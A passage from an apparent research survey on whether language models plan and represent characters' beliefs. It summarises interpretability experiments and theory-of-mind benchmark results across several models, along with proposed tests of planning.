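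Other studies disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports forward and backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes could read the coming rhyme much better from the end of the first line than from inside the second, but only in larger models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) finds that editing features at the line break did not affect the rhyme, and concludes that the small models it tested choose the rhyme only as they write it. It acknowledges that planning may need a larger model, or that the edits may have missed a more distributed plan.

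Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. Even if a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it before the model has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning may create more pressure, because the model then has to continue from its own output. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, so the weak planning they found in couplets may not be typical of current systems.

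### How models track a character's beliefs

To predict a character who lacks some information, a model has to separate what the character believes from what is true. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3-70B does this. In their stories, one character fills a container with beer, for example, and then another fills a different container with coffee. The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their labels to find the label of the right drink, then uses that label to retrieve the drink's name.

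The researchers tested this by copying activations at the final word of the prompt from one story into another. The right answer was "tea", the first drink, in the source story and "coffee", the second drink, in the target story. Copying activations from the late layers changed the target story's answer to "tea", as expected if those layers already held the word. Copying them from the middle layers changed it to "beer", which was the target story's first drink but the wrong answer in both stories. The middle layers therefore held a pointer to the drink's position. If a story says that one character can see the other, the model also retrieves what the observed character did and adds it to the observer's beliefs.

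This machinery may not be specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, gave Qwen2.5-14B three kinds of problem. In the first, a character misses a change in the world. In the second, a photograph shows how things were before the change. In the third, a Python variable is either a copy of a list, which stays the same when the list changes, or a second name for the same list, which changes with it.

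For beliefs, photographs and code variables, one group of attention heads registered whether the item still matched the current state, and a later group retrieved the old or new value. The pattern of effects across heads had a correlation of 0.87 between beliefs and code. Sahin and colleagues also calculated how the first group's activity changes when a photograph is out of date, and added that change while the model answered questions about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more than adding the equivalent change from belief stories did.

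A model can keep track of who knows what using a process that also works for photographs and code, without working out what anyone will do. This doesn't rule out further processes specific to beliefs. In an inverse-planning model, the planner takes beliefs as input.

### From belief to action

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use a person's beliefs to predict their actions. In one of its 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. It is then told that she paid and has to say whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

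| Percentage correct | Knows or not | Next action | Judgment | Next action, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 | 82.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 | not tested |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 | not tested |

GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judgment, far below chance, so it must usually have answered as though Mary knew about the mould. This resembles the curse of knowledge in people but is much stronger. However, a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias in GPT-5 on a version of Birch and Bloom's violin task. The task's story closely resembles the classic false-belief tests, and this similarity may have prompted GPT-5 to consider what the girl in the story knew.

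With a reminder in the prompt, consisting of the question about Mary's knowledge and the model's own answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted nearly every action correctly. The models could therefore usually predict an action from a belief, but often failed to use the belief without a reminder. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same in much smaller models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on actions from 28.9% to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a solved example raised it to 69.7%.

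SimpleToM is weak evidence for or against planning. A model can pass by using a script for shopping to predict that Mary will pay, without comparing her options. A model that fails may have a good planner that starts from the wrong belief. The scores also do not show that the gap persists, because the newest model in the table, GPT-5, dates from 2025.

More recent results are mixed. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a description of what a speaker in a counselling or persuasion dialogue believed, wanted and felt, without the dialogue itself. The models had to choose which of four options showed how the conversation continued. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. The task is unusual, and the researchers kept only 54% of the questions after human review, but a limit shared by all language models would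 not explain Gemini's score.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on beliefs about beliefs. Many earlier questions had shortcuts, so each added layer in the new questions depends on a different event. GPT-6 Sol was right 92.0% of the time when asked what one character believes, and 32.5% of the time when asked what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks. On questions of that depth, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 16.0% and people scored 6.7%, although the people could not reread the story. The questions ask only what characters believe, so they don't test whether a model can use those beliefs to predict what the characters will do.

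The closest behavioural test of planning for a character is in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026), which used an older model. The researchers described a man who can take fruit from a nearby box or a basket about 50 steps away, and varied his beliefs, his tastes and the actual contents in all 243 combinations. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a model that combined beliefs, desires and effort than with versions that left out any of these.

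The researchers then turned the same problem into a choice between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o lacks an abstract model of how mental states cause behaviour. A long wait and a short walk are not equally burdensome, so even a good planner might answer differently in the two settings. Still, the low correlation suggests that GPT-4o relied partly on the wording of each story. The tests date from November 2024 and do not show how current models would perform.

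### What would show planning for a character

Prakash et al. and Sahin et al. examined models' internal processes, but they asked about beliefs. The tests of action prediction did not examine those processes. To show that a model plans for a character, researchers would have to examine its internal processes while it predicts the character's actions.

Researchers could turn the junction from the earlier maze example into a story. Mara wants to reach a café and can go through a gap in a wall or around the wall. The route through the gap is shorter, but she wrongly believes a gate beyond it is locked, so the model should predict she will go around. The researchers would first look for representations of both routes as options for Mara, including the one she will not take. They would then edit the model's representation of her belief about the gate, without changing its representation of the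 gate itself, and check whether it now predicts she will use the gap.

A rule that people avoid locked gates could produce the same switch, so the experiment would also need layouts in which the gap leads to a dead end even if the gate is open. If the same edit changed the prediction only where the gap led to the café, the model would be taking into account where Mara's options lead. The researchers could also disrupt the model's representations of the routes, then ask it which way Mara would go and which way it would go itself. If both answers got worse, that would suggest a shared planner, while damage only to the prediction about Mara would suggest a planner used just for predicting others.

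Such edits may be difficult in a language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tried to change GPT-OSS-20B's own move in a grid world by copying in activations from a version of the grid with the agent or the goal elsewhere. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying all layers always did.

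A smaller network would be easier to study. Researchers could train one to predict the Sokoban agent, whose plans they can already read, and look for the same routes inside the predictor. If adding "never" to the short route in the predictor changed its prediction to the long one, the predictor would be using a representation of the agent's plan. To show that it also compared routes, researchers would have to find its representation of the rejected route and show that making that route more attractive changed the prediction.

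### Reasoning written out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and any planning they do there is visible in the text. In one of Gu and colleagues' stories, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and the model has to predict whether her neighbour will offer to carry it. GPT-4o wrote that helping would put the neighbour at risk of a bite and that staying away was safer, so it predicted that the neighbour would stay away. In this text, GPT-4o compares the consequences of the neighbour's options, as a planner does, but it goes wrong by using its own knowledge of the snake, which the neighbour doesn't have.

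However, the written comparison may only justify an answer GPT-4o would have given anyway, since the model also answered wrongly without writing anything first. Writing out reasoning does not reliably help with these tasks. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on actions in SimpleToM from 49.5% to 62.8%, much less than the reminder did, and slightly lowered Llama-3.1-405B's. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on three theory-of-mind benchmarks.

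A model's written reasoning can also reach the right action by following rules, without comparing that action with any other. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) trains models to write short if–then rules that lead from what a character perceives to what the character believes and does.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises and predicted each other's next action, using the opponent's record and written assessments of its character. On an escalation scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000 points, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models were generally accurate but sometimes badly wrong at the most important moments. Part of their accuracy may come from expecting opponents to keep acting as they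 had. Comparing the models with a rule that always predicts a repeat of the last action would show how much of their accuracy this explains.

Written reasoning is easier to experiment on than activations, because researchers can edit it directly. Yadav and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning to weaker models, whose scores rose by up to 76 percentage points. The text affected their predictions, but reasoning that only stated the right answer would also have raised their scores. A stricter test would change one consequence in the middle of the reasoning, such as the length of a route, and remove everything after it. If the model then completed the comparison differently and changed its prediction to match, the written plan would be helping to produce the prediction.
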